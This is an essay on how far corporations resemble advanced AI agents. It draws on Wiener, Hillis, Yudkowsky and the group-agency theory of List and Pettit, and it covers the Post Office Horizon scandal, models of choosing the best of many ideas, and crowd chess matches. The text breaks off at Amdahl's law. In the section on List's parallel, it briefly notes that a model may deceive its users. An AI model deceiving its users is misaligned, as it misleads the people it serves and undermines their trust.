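# How far corporations and other organisations resemble advanced AI agents

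## What is being compared, and why

Corporations, states and armies join many people into bodies that decide, act and outlast their members. Writers on computing have compared such bodies with intelligent machines since the middle of the twentieth century, and the comparison now often appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) safety. Some who make the comparison think humanity already lives alongside powerful artificial agents and can study how it restrains them. Others think the likeness is superficial, and harmful where it gives false comfort. The dispute is hard to settle while both sides treat corporations and AI as wholes, so it helps to start with their parts.

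### An organisation and an AI agent

An organisation is an arrangement of people, rules, records, information systems and equipment for deciding and acting together. A corporation is one legal form of organisation, which can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. When a bank decides on a loan, an officer interviews the applicant, lending rules set the income required for a loan of that size, files hold the applicant's history, a program turns that history into a score, and a committee approves large loans. None of these makes the decision alone. If the officer resigns, the rules and files remain, and the successor will probably lend to much the same people. It therefore makes some sense to speak of what the bank did, beyond what its officers did, although an organisation must meet further conditions to count as an agent in its own right, or "group agent".

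An AI agent is built on a model, now usually a large language model, which is a program trained on vast quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. A model on its own only produces output, so engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, then generates a step, such as a command to search the web, open a file or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates another step. The loop runs until the model signals that it has finished, or until a preset limit or a person stops it.

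The written instructions, stored notes, tools and permissions around the model serve some of the same purposes as the bank's rules, records, equipment and job descriptions. The resemblance does not extend to the model itself, which is often the same one at every step, whereas the bank has dozens of people with lives and interests outside work.

The usual measure of how much such a loop can accomplish without help is the "time horizon" reported by METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Task length here means how long a human expert would need, not how long the agent runs.

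OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, measures agents' research work inside the firm in a similar way. It estimates that in October 2026, without human intervention, agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. Success rates varied widely with the kind of work, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring the training of new models and 25 per cent of the time at writing the software that runs finished ones. Some tasks that looked complete contained mistakes that took people considerable effort to fix.

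Measuring running time gives more impressive numbers. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is "recursive self-improvement", AI helping to build better AI) recounts a claim that Anthropic, a rival developer, made in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours while building a workplace chat application. This is compatible with a 35 per cent success rate on a day's work, because running time does not measure how often a model succeeds.

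Which figure deserves more weight is disputed. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, according to data from inside OpenAI and Google, agents can do far less in real research than benchmark scores and the forecasts based on them suggest, partly because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong. METR's own Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

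On any of these readings, the agents of 2026 are very different from a corporation that pursues its business for decades. People who compare the two are mostly thinking of a successor to these agents, a "superintelligence", meaning a system that outperforms human beings across a wide range of intellectual tasks. No such system exists yet, which is one reason people compare it to something familiar.

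### Agents, principals and alignment

An agent is anything that forms a picture of its surroundings and uses it to pursue goals. This definition covers people, companies and AI systems, and it leaves open whether an agent is conscious.

Economists use "agent" more narrowly, for someone who acts on another's behalf. "Delegate" is a better name for that role, because the difficulty with delegates is that they are also agents in the broad sense, with their own beliefs and goals. The party a delegate acts for is the principal. Shareholders are principals of a company's directors, an employer is the principal of an employee, and a user is the principal of an AI agent that books a flight. The same party can hold both roles. A manager is a delegate of the board and a principal to the staff, and an AI agent that hands part of its task to another agent is also both.

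Alignment is the degree to which an agent's goals and conduct match what its principals, or people at large, want. These two standards can conflict. A tobacco company that faithfully enriches its shareholders is well aligned with its principals and badly aligned with the public, as is an AI agent that competently helps a fraudster. Complaints about corporations often concern harm to outsiders, while much of the economics of delegation concerns loss to the principal. An argument that treats these as the same problem can seem to prove more than it does.

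### From Wiener's machines to Hillis's hybrids

The comparison is about as old as the digital computer. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954). A review of his earlier book on cybernetics, published in *Le Monde* in December 1948 by the Dominican friar Père Dubarle, led him to it. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on production, markets and opinion and work out the state's best move, as a chess program does.

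Wiener thought such a machine was far too crude to take control of anybody by itself. He feared the people who might use it, and that political leaders might govern just as mechanically without one. He thought this had already begun on both sides of the Cold War, where each side had a machine-like group of men, rather than a computer, making policy with techniques from game theory, the mathematics of strategy.

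Wiener went on to call bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood", because he thought that once an organisation uses people as cogs and levers rather than as responsible human beings, it matters little what the cogs are made of. He compared a decision-making machine that cannot learn to the paw in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, which grants wishes literally: a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as compensation for his son's death at the factory. A machine that can learn is more like the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to decide as people would have decided. Wiener thought that handing a decision to a corporation carries the same danger as handing it to a computer, because people who ask the wrong question will not get the right answer from either.

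His claim covers organisations only in so far as they use people as cogs, a condition that later users of the phrase tend to drop. If a clerk can still ask what an order is for, or refuse it, the organisation has a part that the machine lacks.

The inventor and computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis (2015) described governments, corporations and charities as "semi-autonomous constructions" in *I Think, Therefore AI*. People designed them to serve the common good, he wrote, but the designers were imperfect and the constructions developed goals of their own. He expected thinking machines to turn out the same way, "only more so". But he granted that seven billion people could not feed themselves without organisations.

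Four years later, Hillis (2019) made a bolder claim in *Emergences*, arguing that corporations and nation states are hybrids of people and technology that are already superhuman in some respects and weak in others. They are probably not conscious, and their goals match those of no one connected with them, whether founder, shareholder, employee or customer. Hillis argued that information technology had changed them in two ways. It let them hold together at sizes that had once required skyscrapers full of people whose job was to telephone others in the same firm. It also took discretion away from staff. An employee could once quietly decline to apply a senseless or unkind rule, but cannot make an exception when the rule is coded into the software. Hillis asked why we should worry about hypothetical machines when there is a real example to practise on.

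Rodney Brooks, a roboticist in Hillis's audience, objected that the East India Company grew enormous without computers. Hillis answered that the company had been less tightly coordinated. Brooks later answered his own objection better by noting that the company had trained its clerks to write and calculate in the same way, so that any one of them could replace another. If standard handwriting counts as information technology, hybrids are much older than Hillis suggested, and the case for calling organisations hybrids is stronger.

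Hillis also gave a theoretical reason why nobody controls these organisations. He cited Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics, which in his wording holds that a controller must have as many states as the thing it controls. No individual has as many states as a large corporation. But this argument only counts against complete control by one person. A regulator or a court is itself an organisation with a great many states, and someone who only wants to stop a company from dumping waste in a river does not need to match it in everything else it does. Hillis himself accepted that people have some power over corporate goals.

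The psychologist Alison Gopnik raised the objection that matters most for AI. On one historian's account, corporations and nation states of this kind arrived with industrialisation, and since then individuals have on average got more of what they want, including better health and fewer accidents. She said no principle dictates that the goals of corporations must be misaligned with human ones. Hillis replied that the issue is the balance of power, and that technology has lately done more to help large companies coordinate than to help individuals influence them. Neither offered a measurement of that balance. Gopnik's evidence shows that powerful organisations and improving lives can go together, but it doesn't explain why they have, which anyone who expects the same of AI needs to know.

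### What people conclude from the comparison

Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, describes three conclusions people draw once they accept that a corporation is a kind of misaligned superintelligence. Some conclude that corporations are the real danger and should be controlled far more tightly or abolished. Others conclude that misaligned superhuman agents are tolerable, and AI therefore no cause for alarm, because corporations have helped to bring about enormous growth in wealth and well-being with, in their view, little harm. Still others think society has learnt to control corporations well enough to benefit from them, and that its methods may have lessons for AI. Miles observes that the choice between the first two conclusions mostly follows people's politics, and he considers only whether society's methods have lessons for AI.

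People draw different conclusions from the resemblance between corporations and advanced AI agents, so the resemblance alone cannot settle which is right. That depends on a further belief, usually unstated, about why corporations behave as they do. If corporations are dangerous, that may justify stricter company law, but it does not make AI any safer. The reassuring conclusion holds only if the causes of any good record corporations have are also at work in AI. One likely cause, which Miles mentions, is that corporations react slowly enough for governments sometimes to keep up with them, and a fast AI system would not have that limit. Lessons from corporations have to be checked one at a time, because a contract, an audit and a prison sentence work in different ways.

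Miles also assumes, for simplicity, that corporations do not use AI. This is a fair first approximation, but it no longer describes AI companies. TechRadar reports that OpenAI estimated median daily spending on coding agents among its researchers at $2,400 in October 2026.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue at length that superhuman AI could destroy humanity, objects to calling corporations "superintelligences". The word calls to mind a system that thinks much faster than people and can rework its own basic algorithms, and corporations can do neither. He warns that using it for corporations commits the "noncentral fallacy", in which a speaker applies a category's name to an atypical member and the audience responds as if it were a typical one.

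A listener may attribute an advanced AI's properties to a firm and think the firm more formidable than it is, or attribute a firm's properties to superintelligent AI and infer that it would be no more dangerous than a firm. Yudkowsky places the second inference in a family of errors he calls the harmless supernova fallacy, in the version "precedented therefore harmless". The same reasoning would imply that people could survive a supernova because they have survived smaller explosions. In his view, someone who says that corporations are the real danger has changed the subject unless they first show that superintelligent AI is either harmless or improbable.

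The comparison still has some use. Yudkowsky accepts that corporations inherit many abilities of advanced agents from the people in them. To avoid reducing the argument to the claim that intelligence is all a matter of degree, he proposes considering each property of an advanced agent separately and asking whether corporations have it in full.

Organisations and AI agents can share a property for different reasons, and a remedy that works on one may then do nothing to the other. An inference from organisations to AI therefore holds only where the mechanism behind it is present in both. Wiener's warning about literal wishes meets this condition. It concerns a delegate that carries out an instruction as given, without checking it against what the principal wanted, and both a sales department and an AI agent can fit that description. The deterrent effect of prison does not carry over as it stands,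 because it works on a company through directors and managers who fear for themselves, and an AI agent contains no such people.

Hillis's employee who bends an unkind rule is a harder case. The organisation behaves better than its rules because someone inside it has a conscience. Training might give an AI model a disposition with the same effect, but whether it has done so depends on the training, and experience with decent clerks can't settle it. Organisations can also lose this mechanism, as Hillis noticed, when software applies the rule. When a mechanism is missing from either organisations or AI, the comparison can't show whether AI is safe or dangerous on that point, and the evidence has to come from AI itself.

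## How an organisation comes to act as one agent

A bank with thousands of staff can refuse a loan as one body only if something turns their separate opinions and actions into a single decision. Philosophers who study groups have worked out in some detail what this requires. Some of their account applies to agents of any kind, while the rest applies only because organisations are made up of people.

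### The conditions for group agency

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the most discussed account in *Group Agency* (2011). List restates its three conditions in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and they make the broad definition of an agent more exact. An agent has beliefs (states that represent how things are), goals (states that represent how it would like things to be) and the capacity to act on its goals in line with its beliefs. A company that keeps sales forecasts, has a plan to grow and opens branches where the forecasts are highest meets all three.

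A group can act together without being an agent. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, imagines strangers on a beach who form a chain into the water to save a drowning child. None of them could do this alone, but nothing in their organisation settles what they would have done if there had been a life raft or a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for making plans, and these usually settle what it would do if a supplier failed. List excludes strikes for a similar reason, because the strikers cooperate but the agents are still the individual strikers. The members of a group agent may quarrel a good deal over its direction, but it still counts as one agent as long as nobody can explain its conduct without treating it as one.

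According to Pettit, the members of an organisation, unlike ants that follow their programming more or less mechanically, have to go along knowingly with what the group requires of them. They also have to accept that their colleagues will do the same in other roles. Pettit calls this acquiescence. It need not be free, since a worker who takes a factory job to avoid starvation still knows that the work helps to run the factory. But acquiescing is something the worker does and could in principle stop doing.

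### French's decision structure

Members of an organisation acquiesce in a structure for making decisions. Peter French, who argued in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) that corporations are moral persons, called it the corporation's internal decision structure. He said it consists of a chart of posts and levels of authority, and a set of rules that determine when a decision by the people in those posts counts as a decision of the corporation. A finance director who tells friends that the firm ought to buy a rival has only expressed an opinion, but if the director votes for the purchase at a properly called board meeting and the motion passes, the firm has decided to buy. French concluded that corporations can form intentions and act on them. Pettit regards French's internal decision structure as broadly what he and List call a group's organisational structure.

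The official chart is often a poor guide to how people reach decisions. An executive's assistant may have more influence than half the board. This is a serious problem for French's account if the structure he describes is the published chart. It matters less if the structure is the routines staff follow, although an outsider then has to discover those routines by watching.

Suppose, for example, that a café owner asks her bank for £80,000 to open a second café. A loan officer enters her takings, rent and debts in a file, and a credit agency supplies a record of two missed payments. This file is the bank's picture of her, and the bank will act on it even if the officer knows something it leaves out, such as that she was in hospital when she missed the payments.

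To decide on the application, the bank has to apply a standard to the file. A year earlier its risk committee, wanting fewer losses on small firms, ruled that applicants must score at least 640 on the bank's credit scale. Through that rule, the bank applies its goals to applicants whom no committee member will ever meet. Using weights that analysts worked out from thousands of old loans, a program gives the café owner a score of 610 and marks the application for refusal under the rule. A credit manager takes the last step, and she may overrule the program if a score falls no more than 20 points short. This one falls 30 short, so she signs the refusal. Under the bank's rules, her signature turns the program's output into the bank's decision, although it adds no information about the café.

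It is hard to name a person who refused this loan. The officer would have granted it, the committee had never heard of the café, the analysts have since left and the manager had no power to approve it. But the refusal followed a rule that the committee controls. The owner would have got the money with better takings, and if losses rise next year, the committee can move the threshold to 660 and change the outcome for thousands of applicants, whatever their loan officers think. Pettit describes this as arm's-length control, in which whoever speaks for the group lets standard routines handle the cases and stands by to intervene.

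An offer signed by the manager would have bound the bank in the same way. A person who breaks a promise can sometimes excuse it by saying they misread their own intentions. According to Pettit, an organisation cannot use this excuse, because its official statements create its intentions.

### The discursive dilemma

Only one person had to sign the refusal, but when several people decide together, combining their views is harder than it looks. Suppose three directors must decide whether to launch a product, and all agree that the company should do so if and only if the product is both safe and profitable.

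| | Safe? | Profitable? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | yes | yes | yes |
| Director B | yes | no | no |
| Director C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the board adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the product is safe, that it is profitable, that the company should launch any product that is both, and that it should not launch this one. No agent can act on all of those judgements. This is the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) presents it as the general form of a paradox that legal scholars had found in courts with several judges.

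The board can avoid this problem by voting only on the premises, that the product is safe and that it is profitable, and accepting the conclusion that follows. Each premise passes by two votes to one, which commits the board to a launch that two of its three directors oppose. Alternatively, the board can vote only on the launch and reject it by two to one. This respects what most directors want but leaves the board unable to give a reason, because a majority thinks the product is safe and a majority thinks it is profitable. The directors hold the same opinions in both cases, so whoever chooses the voting procedure can determine whether the product is launched.

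A third condition, that the product be lawful, widens the gap. Suppose director A thinks the product is unlawful, B thinks it is unprofitable and C thinks it is unsafe, but each thinks it meets the other two conditions. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so a board that votes on each condition separately will launch the product even though every director thinks it should not.

A group's judgement on a question therefore need not match the majority's view of that question, or any member's view. It still depends on the members, since their votes on the premises, together with the procedure, determine it completely. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the same problem affects majority voting and every other procedure that accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives every member equal weight and settles each question in the same way from the members' views on that question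 alone. Voting on the premises avoids the problem because it treats the launch differently from the other questions. Rule by one person avoids it by giving that person all the weight, but Pettit notes that one might then describe the result as a powerful individual with many helpers, not as a group agent.

Pettit's simplest remedy is a "straw vote". The directors vote on each question in turn and check every result against the earlier ones. If the result on the launch conflicts with those, they discuss which result to give up. They might accept the launch, or decide after all that the product is unsafe or unprofitable. Their individual votes do not dictate the choice, and in this sense Pettit thinks a group has to make up its own mind. If no one will give way, they may fail as a group and have to disband.

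### When software holds the rule

A loan officer who acquiesces in a rule can still argue a customer's case or quietly bend the rule when applying it. Hillis observed that software removes this freedom. In the hypothetical bank, the only discretion left is the manager's 20 points, a figure that somebody chose.

Software of this kind makes an organisation more of a single agent, because the organisation's conduct follows its policy more closely. The software also spreads mistakes, since a fault in a shared program can harm customers everywhere, while a careless clerk harms only the customers they serve.

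The British Post Office's Horizon system shows how much harm such a fault can do. Branches recorded their business in Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office could hold the subpostmaster who ran the branch liable for the missing money. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of subpostmasters wrongfully prosecuted at about 1,000. Some people were held liable for small sums and others went to prison, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025).

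The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report on 8 July 2025. According to the BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims*, he found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide, that ten of them had attempted it, and that more than 13 people may have killed themselves.

In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Williams attributed the suffering to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy. In terms of group agency, Horizon's figures had become the Post Office's beliefs about its branches. An organisation's official statements can determine what it believes even when the belief is false, such as a belief that money is missing from a till.

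The case supports Hillis only in part. Horizon produced false shortfalls, but people decided to prosecute and could have stopped. The inquiry found that the Post Office's leaders had good reason to know of Horizon's faults, yet in prosecuting subpostmasters they "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Some senior people knew that the version in use until 2010 could make errors. Less senior employees also "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could go wrong (Neighbourhood Retailer, *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*). The organisation kept acting on a belief that some of its own members had reason to doubt, because it gave the official record more weight than their doubts.

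Responding to the report on the scandal, the Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, said in a statement that lots of people had made choices over two decades. He also spoke of the organisation as a whole, saying that "as an organisation, we let them down". Philosophers disagree about whether talking about the organisation adds anything to talking about the people.

### Are group agents fictions?

List's argument that groups can literally be agents starts from the social sciences. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as an agent that pursues profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List argues that when our best explanations require a property, we have provisional grounds for thinking it real, as we do with gravity.

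Spiegel (2026) rejects this conclusion in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*. She draws on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how early humans came to hunt with a common goal, and argues that a group consists only of individuals who have synchronised their intentions, including at least the intention to belong to the group. She treats the statement that Facebook broke privacy rules as convenient shorthand, and compares such talk to thermodynamics, which describes a gas compactly although its laws reduce to the statistics of its particles.

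Spiegel also thinks List and Pettit infer too much from the discursive dilemma. If majority voting produces a contradiction, we can say that the directors have failed to form a group, or the directors can adjust their procedure until they find a result they all accept. Neither course requires a new entity with a mind. She answers the argument that we need group agents to assign blame by saying that every penalty on a company falls on individuals, sometimes on an employee who loses a job over something she knew nothing about.

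The comparison with gases does not clearly help Spiegel. Physicists explain temperature by the motion of particles, but few conclude that temperature is a fiction. Her point about the dilemma is stronger, because the directors' votes and their willingness to follow a procedure explain the board's decision. List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes cannot change unless something changes among its members. But they deny that one can infer the group's view on a question from its members' views on that question, and Spiegel does not show that one can.

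Pettit's other reply concerns dealings with outsiders. His *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014) holds that these dealings provide the evidence of a group's agency, and that the groups we recognise as agents can all make contracts and commitments. He denies that such groups are "fronts for individual agents". For example, a bank's creditors rely on a promise that will still bind the bank after the manager who signed it has left. Spiegel can answer that people will have to keep the promise, and Pettit would agree, since he says that members remain ultimately in charge. The two sides then disagree less about how a bank works than about what should be called "real". The comparison with AI depends only on the more modest claim that treating an organisation as an agent helps to predict what it will do.

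Lars Moen, who takes the fictionalist side in *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), also attacks that claim, arguing that List and Pettit underestimate how strategically group members behave towards one another. In the product launch example, suppose the board votes on the premises, and Director B, who thinks the product safe but unprofitable, mainly wants to stop the launch. B can do this by voting "no" on safety. Safety then fails by two to one, and the board rejects the launch on the official ground that the product is unsafe, which only Director C believes. Explaining the decision by the board's belief about safety would miss its actual cause, which was B's wish to stop the launch.

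This objection is strongest for small bodies whose members care about the result and can foresee one another's votes. It is much weaker for the refused loan, because the officer would have gained nothing by misreporting the café's takings and a program did the calculation. Treating an organisation as one agent therefore works better for its routine business than for boardroom disputes.

### List's parallel with AI, and its limit

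None of the three conditions for agency refers to people, and List concludes that an AI system can meet them as well as a company can. He even calls group agents a special case of AI, running on social instead of electronic "hardware". He borrows the term "social software" from the computer scientist Rohit Parikh, who treats procedures such as voting rules as computations that people carry out. Organisations and AI systems both combine information from several sources, revise their beliefs as new information arrives, and need some overall consistency to act at all.

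List also cites a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts something as an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. Companies and sophisticated AI systems both pass this test, though List treats passing as good evidence of agency rather than as what makes something an agent.

Some of the mechanisms carry over exactly to teams of AI agents. The discursive dilemma, for example, is a matter of logic and does not depend on who votes. If three AI models take separate votes on whether a product is safe, profitable and ready to launch, their majorities can contradict one another just as the directors' did.

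The main limit of the parallel is that organisations are made of agents and language models are not. List acknowledges that group agents "coalesce out of human agents", whereas people typically design an AI system and put it into operation without being parts of it. A board has beliefs and aims, and so do its directors. A language model consists of billions of numbers and the operations that combine them, and no single number has beliefs or aims. List and Pettit noticed the same difference between an organisation's members and the neurons in a brain, and thought it did not undermine their claim that groups are agents. They may well be right, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to control AI by methods that work on organisations.

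An organisation's members have their own interests, so it can go wrong in ways that a single model cannot. Director B, for example, misreported a belief to get a result. A model may also deceive its users, but the numbers inside it have no interests, so the cause must be different. Members also have consciences, unlike the numbers inside a model, so they can object to what the organisation is doing. Each Horizon prosecution needed people to go along with it, and any of them might have refused or reported what they knew.

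One of List's referees suggested that organisations respond to moral reasons only because their members do. List replied that what matters is whether the organisation as a whole responds, and that another mechanism might produce the same response in an AI system. His reply is sound in principle, and he bases proposals about legal responsibility on it, but he concedes that building moral agency into a machine is difficult.

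## What organisations can do that individuals cannot, and where AI goes further

The way an organisation makes decisions also limits how much of its members' ability it can use. Yudkowsky argues that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had needed to win at the board game Go in 2010, he argues, it would probably have picked its strongest player and played little better than that person. Both companies employ plenty of clever people, so the difference must come from the tasks.

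AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, sorts such cases using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms. A speed superintelligence would think as people do but much faster, a collective superintelligence would combine many minds into something far more capable than any present group, and a quality superintelligence would have better thoughts. Corporations come closest to the collective kind. They can sell coffee in thousands of places at once, but no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute, and according to the site, ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have invented general relativity. Nobody can run that experiment, but some simple models show when adding people helps and when it stops helping.

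### Specialisation

An organisation can divide a task among specialists. In Miles's example, a rocket company employs separate experts in engines, aerodynamics, structure and electronics. Nobody could master all of these fields, so the company designs better rockets than any individual. Yet it knows little more about aerodynamics than its best aerodynamicist. Miles calls this an intelligence that is superhumanly broad but not superhumanly high.

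The pieces also have to fit together, so if the engine team adds 50 kilograms, it has to tell the structural engineers, who then work out what that changes. Large organisations spend much of their time on such messages. A language model needs fewer, because a single model was trained on texts about all these subjects and can use information about engines to answer a question about structures.

AI systems still gain from specialisation. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), who leads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, calls its scientific models "highly specialized". He expects more general systems to use them as tools. A general model that needed a protein's structure, for example, could run AlphaFold to predict it.

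### Choosing the best of many ideas

Some tasks, such as devising a strategy, cannot be divided among people, but a company can ask many people for a whole strategy and keep the best. Miles models the quality of each person's idea as a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120.

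If n people have ideas independently and the company always picks the best one, the expected quality of its choice is

expected best = mean + SD × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and SD 1. The largest draw is below some value x only if all n draws are, so if a single draw has probability Φ(x) of being below x, the largest has probability Φ(x)ⁿ. The average of that distribution is m(n), which comes to about 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best idea should therefore score about 111 with two people, 150 with 100 and 165 with 1,000.

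Miles, who simulated the model instead of calculating it, gives lower figures: 107 for two people, about 125 for 100 and about 135 for 1,000. These fit an SD of 10 to 12, not the 20 he states. The mismatch doesn't affect his main point that returns diminish quickly. With an SD of 20, the first 100 people raise the expected score by 50 points, and the next 900 add only 15. Seven billion people would reach about 228, a figure Miles leaves his viewers to work out.

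In this model a team of 1,000 is superhuman in one sense, because an individual would have an idea worth 165 only about once in 1,700 attempts. But each of the team's ideas still comes from one of its members. A system whose ordinary ideas scored 170 would, on average, beat the team with its first attempt, and adding people to the team would be a very expensive way to catch up.

Miles acknowledges that the model overstates how well organisations do because it treats people's ideas as independent. Colleagues went to similar universities and read the same reports, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If any two people's ideas have a correlation of ρ, each idea's deviation from the mean has a shared part and an individual part, and the SD of the individual part is √(1−ρ) times the original SD. Choosing the best idea doesn't change the shared part, so the expected gain shrinks to SD × √(1−ρ)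 × m(n).

| Ideas (n) | m(n) | Expected best, ρ = 0 | Expected best, ρ = 0.5 | Expected best, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 | 108 | 104 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 | 122 | 110 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 | 135 | 116 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 | 146 | 121 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a thousand people do about as well as four independent ones. This matters for AI because the cheapest way to get a thousand AI advisers is to run one model a thousand times. Developers can add some randomness to each run so that the answers differ, but every copy will share any misconception the model acquired in training. A company that wants useful opinions from AI may do better with several different models than with more copies of one.

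### Recognising the best idea

The model also assumes that the company can tell which idea is best. If managers rate the ideas imperfectly, and their ratings have a correlation of r with true quality, the expected quality of the idea they choose is mean + SD × r × m(n). When r is 0.5, choosing from a thousand independent ideas gives an expected quality of about 132, which a perfect judge could get from a dozen.

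Miles points out that judging an idea, though often easier than having it, can still be hard. Anyone can see that a rocket is badly designed when it explodes, but seeing it in the blueprints takes nearly the same skills as designing a rocket that works. He concludes that leaders' ability to recognise good ideas limits an organisation's strategic intelligence. Yudkowsky goes further and suggests that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their chief executive.

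Miles's example comes from Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Professional commentators at first thought its move 37 in the second game was a mistake. Hassabis calls the move decisive, because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The professional An Younggil admired the move but thought Lee answered it superbly and that control of the game changed hands several times before the endgame.

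According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose the move. If ten thousand people each independently suggested one move, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them proposed it. A large enough company could therefore have had the idea. Miles argues that the company would never have played the move, because whoever was in charge would have thought it was a blunder, as the commentators did.

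That may be too strong. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. Move 37 baffled him at first, but he said that after about ten seconds he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board. So at least one person could recognise the idea, though he had spent months watching AlphaGo play. A company can raise its r by listening to people like him, and it can also ask an AI system which ideas are good. Either way, its managers need a reason to trust a judgement they can't check themselves.

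### A champion against a crowd

Miles and Yudkowsky both cite a chess game as evidence that groups combine strategic ability badly. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, played over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join and that chose each move by vote. Kasparov won in 62 moves. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) describes the team's four coaches, who were aged 14 to 19 and each recommended a move independently.

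Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. More than 50,000 people took part, most of them far weaker than Kasparov and none as strong, and on one move 2.4 per cent of the votes were for illegal moves. Yet Kasparov said he had put more effort into this game than any other, and that he often couldn't tell who was winning. An earlier World Team had lost easily to another former champion, Anatoly Karpov. Nielsen attributes the difference to coordination, and above all to one of the coaches, the 15-year-old Irina Krush.

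Most of the experts ignored the public forum, but Krush read it and collected the best analysis there. She built a public "analysis tree", a branching record of possible moves and replies with the arguments for and against each. The tree saved people from repeating each other's work and gave voters a reason to accept a surprising move. For the tenth move, she recommended one that nobody had played in a recorded game, and she persuaded another coach to recommend it too. It won 53 per cent of the vote, and Kasparov called it "a great move". The World Team followed her recommendation on each of the next forty moves. In the model's terms, Krush reduced the errors in the team's judgement of its own ideas.

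This success made the team dependent on Krush. Late in the game, the team followed her in giving up a pawn, although another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a different move. Later computer analysis showed that Bacrot's move would have drawn and that Krush's led to a forced loss.

Some readers of Nielsen's essay doubted that the crowd had contributed much. One strong player argued that the important work was done by Krush and the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who corresponded with her. Foolish votes, he said, were scattered over so many moves that they cancelled out. He added that playing one move a day removed much of Kasparov's advantage, because his opponents could consult books and try out moves on a board instead of in their heads. At that pace, he would have bet on a team of three ordinary grandmasters to beat Kasparov. But Krush said that advice from many people had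 shaped her recommendations.

Both accounts imply that a few people who pool their analysis can play better than any of them could alone, whereas Miles says that a team of good players will lose to one very good one. Neither account shows that the other 50,000 added much, and under the model, most of the gain should come from the first few good players. The game was also a poor test of either side's strength because Kasparov read the World Team's discussions while it was going on, and few companies can read their rivals' strategy papers.

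Later crowds have had mixed results. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, beat a team from his native Norway in 2014, and that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 opponents in 2024. But in 2025 Carlsen only drew with a crowd of 143,000, in a game that, according to Michigan Public (2025), lasted six and a half weeks. They played a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces, which makes memorised openings much less useful.

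The 143,000 players who drew with Magnus Carlsen had five coaches. On the fifth move, 35 per cent of them voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and a better one won by only 700 votes, according to TarjeiJS in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. After that, the players began to discuss dangerous moves in advance and agree on replies. Carlsen said that he had been slightly better early on and that they then "didn't give me a single chance".

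None of these crowds beat a reigning or former world champion. A few games cannot establish a general law about groups, and a company, unlike a crowd, can hire the best players and ignore everyone else. But the games fit the view that good organisation can bring a group up to about the level of the best individual strategists, and they are no evidence that it can take a group far beyond that level.

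### Parallel work

Organisations have a much clearer advantage when people can work on different parts of a task at the same time. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each. They can't split a simulation of a thousand seconds this way, because whoever calculates second 100 has to wait for the result of second 99. Most real work has both parallel and serial parts.

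Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the most that extra workers can achieve. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel and N workers share it equally, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

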